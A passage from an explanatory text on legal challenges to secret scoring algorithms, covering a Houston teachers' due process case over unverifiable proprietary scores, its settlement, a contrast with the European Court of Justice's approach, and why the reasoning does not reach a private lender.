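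The teachers argued that this denied them due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedures before the government takes away a protected interest such as a job. Their expert testified that without the company's equations, code and assumptions, nobody could effectively challenge a score. The court found that the scores could contain errors, from data-entry mistakes to faulty code, and that the district would not promptly correct even a known error. Correcting one teacher's score could require recalculating everybody else's. The court let the due process claim go to trial.

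The judge reasoned that if a public body bases such important decisions on a secret algorithm that people cannot check, the proper remedy is to end the policy rather than make the company reveal its secrets. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to use these scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores could not be verified.

In Europe, the Court of Justice lets a company keep using a secret model if it explains its decisions and submits disputed information for confidential review. The judge in Houston, by contrast, would have let the company keep its secret but stopped the school district from using the scores to dismiss people. Ana could not use his reasoning against a private lender, because the constitutional guarantee of due process binds only the government.
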